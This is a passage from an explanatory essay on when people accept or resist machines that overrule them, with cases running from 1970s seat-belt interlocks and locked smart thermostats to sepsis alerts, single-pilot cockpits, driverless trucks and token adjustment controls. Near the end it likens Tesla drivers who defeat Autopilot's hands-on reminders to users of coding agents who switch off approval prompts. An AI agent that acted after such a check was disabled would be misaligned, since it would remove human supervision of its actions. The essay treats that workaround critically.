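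Congress responded within about a year of the rule taking effect. Its bill would prohibit the interlock and continuous buzzers, according to an October 25, 1974, memorandum to President Gerald Ford in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974). Ford signed the bill two days later, and in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) he still urged Americans to wear their belts. According to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*, the law limited the buzzer to eight seconds, and owners could disconnect the interlocks they already had.

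Drivers objected more to being forced to wear a seat belt than to the safety reasoning behind the interlock, since driving unbelted was in fact more dangerous. Letting them start the car unbelted after a delay would have made the interlock a soft limit. Some drivers would have used that option every day, but the interlock might have stayed in use.

Drivers accept some machines that overrule them. Antilock brakes release and reapply the brakes however hard the driver presses the pedal. Most cars have no switch to turn them off, yet drivers did not revolt as they did against the interlock. They act rarely, and they help drivers do what they are already trying to do.

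### Colorado's locked thermostats

On August 30, 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado couldn't turn up their air conditioning. They had joined a program that let the electricity company Xcel Energy adjust their smart thermostats when demand was high. Customers received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. They could normally override an adjustment, but that afternoon their thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed locked for hours.

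Denver7, the Denver television station that broke the story, spoke to a customer whose thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) and found reports of homes as hot as 88°F (31°C). Xcel replied that the program was voluntary and that this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override the settings.

The company had a practical reason for the lock, since a program that people can leave at any moment is less useful to a grid operator. If the program reduces each household's demand by 1.5 kilowatts, 22,000 households save 33 megawatts. If 30% of them override it, the saving falls by about 10 megawatts during the emergency that the company has been paying them to help with.

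But after six years of working overrides, customers had learned that they could always change their minds, whatever the terms allowed. They had also agreed in advance, without knowing how hot the day would be or who would be at home. An override that cost the customer that year's $25 would have kept most of the saving and still let a household with a sick relative cool a room. The case doesn't show how most customers felt, because those who hardly noticed had no reason to call a television station.

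### Lane and speed assistance

Cars that let drivers turn off safety systems offer better evidence, because researchers can count how many drivers do so. In a 2018 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked cars brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to avoid one were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, or steer them back, were on in only 51%.

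The same drivers, or very similar ones, therefore accepted automatic emergency braking but often refused lane systems, most likely because the lane systems annoyed them. A car seldom needs to brake in an emergency, but a driver who changes lanes without signaling may set off the lane system several times in one trip. By the early 2020s, the institute found lane systems switched on in a large majority of cars. Better systems and greater familiarity could both explain the change.

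The European Union has tried to allow for this reaction. Since July 2024, it has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which at a minimum alerts drivers who exceed the limit. Drivers can always go faster by pressing the accelerator, and they can switch the system off, but it comes back on whenever they restart the car. Having to switch it off each time irritates drivers who dislike the system, and some manufacturers have added a shortcut for them. Renault, for example, fits a button that applies the driver's preferred safety settings in two presses.

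### Cars without a steering wheel

Surveys from the 2010s found that large majorities of Americans wanted to keep manual controls in driverless cars, though almost none of the respondents had ridden in one. In a 2015 survey by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, 96% of American drivers wanted completely self-driving cars to have a steering wheel and pedals or some other controls. Two years later, 87% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey said they would favor requiring a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency.

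In early 2025, the motoring organization AAA reported that 61% of US drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, while 13% would trust one, up from 9% the year before. AAA asked about trust and fear, not about controls, so these figures can't show whether demand for a steering wheel has fallen.

Many people will give up the option to take over when they only need to get somewhere, can ask the car to pull over, and can book a human driver next time. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in cars with steering wheels that passengers weren't supposed to touch. These rides don't contradict the surveys, because people who order a robotaxi are presumably less worried than those who don't.

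### Nurses who can't overrule an alert

Nurses have to use the software their hospital chooses. In 2023, Lisa Bannon reported in the Wall Street Journal on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's system warned that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe believed the alert was wrong because the patient had leukemia, which can also cause a high white blood cell count. The hospital's rules still called for a blood test, and Beebe did it. Nurses could override the alert with a doctor's approval but risked discipline if they turned out to be wrong.

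Bannon also cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by their union, National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of these, 17% could override the decision, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it at all. A union's survey may attract nurses with complaints, so the figures are a poor guide to how common the problem is. But the survey does separate nurses who can override a decision themselves from those who need permission, a distinction that a hospital's policy can easily blur.

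The union has since published a bill of rights on AI that includes a right to exercise professional judgment. It is concerned with jobs as well as responsibility, because it fears that hospitals will use the software to replace skilled nurses. Neither motive makes the other insincere. But some nurses' overrides would be wrong, and a missed case of sepsis can kill. Hospitals could deal with much of the problem by letting nurses overrule the alert, recording the reason and having a doctor review the decision promptly, provided that honest mistakes didn't lead to discipline.

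State laws have so far given more protection against insurers' algorithms than against hospitals'. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from relying on AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed similar limits in 2025. These laws wouldn't have helped Beebe, because they apply to insurers rather than hospitals.

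### Pilots who want a colleague

Pilots' unions are more concerned with keeping a second pilot in the cockpit than with keeping a manual override. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The European Cockpit Association has campaigned against this under the slogan "One Means None", and the Air Line Pilots Association in North America also wants at least two pilots on the flight deck.

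The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on flying with one pilot at the controls and published the conclusions in 2025. The research couldn't show that this would be as safe in today's cockpits as flying with two. It raised concerns about detecting when a lone pilot has fallen ill, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of a colleague to check for mistakes. The agency turned its attention to how more advanced cockpits could help two-pilot crews.

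The unions have an interest in how many pilots airlines employ, but an independent regulator reached much the same conclusion. Accident history also gives them some support, since a third pilot recognized the fault on the Lion Air flight of October 28, 2018. The regulator's finding is about present cockpits, though, and an aircraft that could land itself safely after a pilot collapsed would weaken the argument. A union that still opposed the change then would be doing so more to protect its members' jobs.

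### Drivers who want to stay on board

The Teamsters, an American union that represents truck drivers, backed two California bills to require a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. The legislature passed both by large majorities. Governor Newsom vetoed the first in 2023, saying that existing law gave regulators enough authority, and vetoed the second in 2024. In April 2026 the state adopted rules that authorize autonomous trucks.

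The drivers' safety argument is weaker than the pilots'. An airline pilot flies and manages the aircraft, but a safety operator in a self-driving truck mostly watches, as Uber's operator in Tempe was meant to do. A person on board would be more useful after something went wrong, when they could set out warning signs, check the load or move a stalled truck for the police.

An override rule is an indirect way to protect jobs. It keeps a paid operator in the cab only until lawmakers decide that the operator no longer adds safety. Retraining, severance pay or a slower introduction of driverless trucks would address the loss of work more openly, but unions may find it easier to win votes by talking about an 80,000-pound truck with nobody in it.

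### When the objection fails

People whose objections fail often look for a workaround. Some Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel to stop Autopilot's reminders to hold it, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a device made for that purpose. These drivers already had an override but, like users of coding agents who switch off approval prompts, were trying to escape the duty to supervise that came with it.

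**Disuse** is harder to notice. A person may ignore a system's advice or follow it only when a supervisor is watching. *The guarded engagement loop* suggests that chatbot users who see errors may instead keep using the AI model but change how they interact with it. If they hold back, they get worse answers, which seem to confirm their doubts. A company that counts only active users would record these people as having accepted the system.

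Acceptance can also grow with experience, as it did in the river experiment. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear seat belts. State laws, police enforcement and decades of habit achieved this without an interlock, so it is weak evidence that the interlock should have been kept. But it does show that people's first reaction to a safety measure may not predict how they will feel about it later.

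### Whether a token control is honest

If permission to change a forecast by two percentiles works as well as permission to change it by ten, a designer might be tempted to offer the smallest control that keeps people content. Some everyday buttons do nothing at all. In 2004 the New York Times reported that most of New York's pedestrian crossing buttons no longer affected the lights, though people kept pressing them.

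Participants in the adjustment experiments knew the limit before they chose and had to type a sentence describing it, so they were not deceived in this way. A small, clearly labeled control need not deceive users, and it may do some good if it persuades them to use a better forecaster.

A limited override can mislead users about how well it protects them. Suppose a model ranks a student 40 percentiles too low, and a teacher who knows the student notices. If the ranking can be changed by at most two percentiles, the teacher can correct only a twentieth of the error. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. They were right in that case, but the same confidence could lead people to accept a bad algorithm. Some experimental evidence suggests that people who can change forecasts freely rely about as much on a poor algorithm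 as on a good one if they haven't practiced the task.

A token control is more troubling when someone other than its user bears the consequences. A shopper who can only slightly adjust a recommendation loses little if it is wrong. A caseworker who can adjust a benefit amount by only 2% may feel involved in the decision and may later have to answer for it, but can do almost nothing for a family that receives too little money.

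Designers can avoid most of this by stating what a control changes, by how much, and what it can't correct. They could also combine a small everyday adjustment with a larger override that requires a reason and a second person's review. The teacher could then report the 40-percentile error, and the designers would learn that the model had made it.
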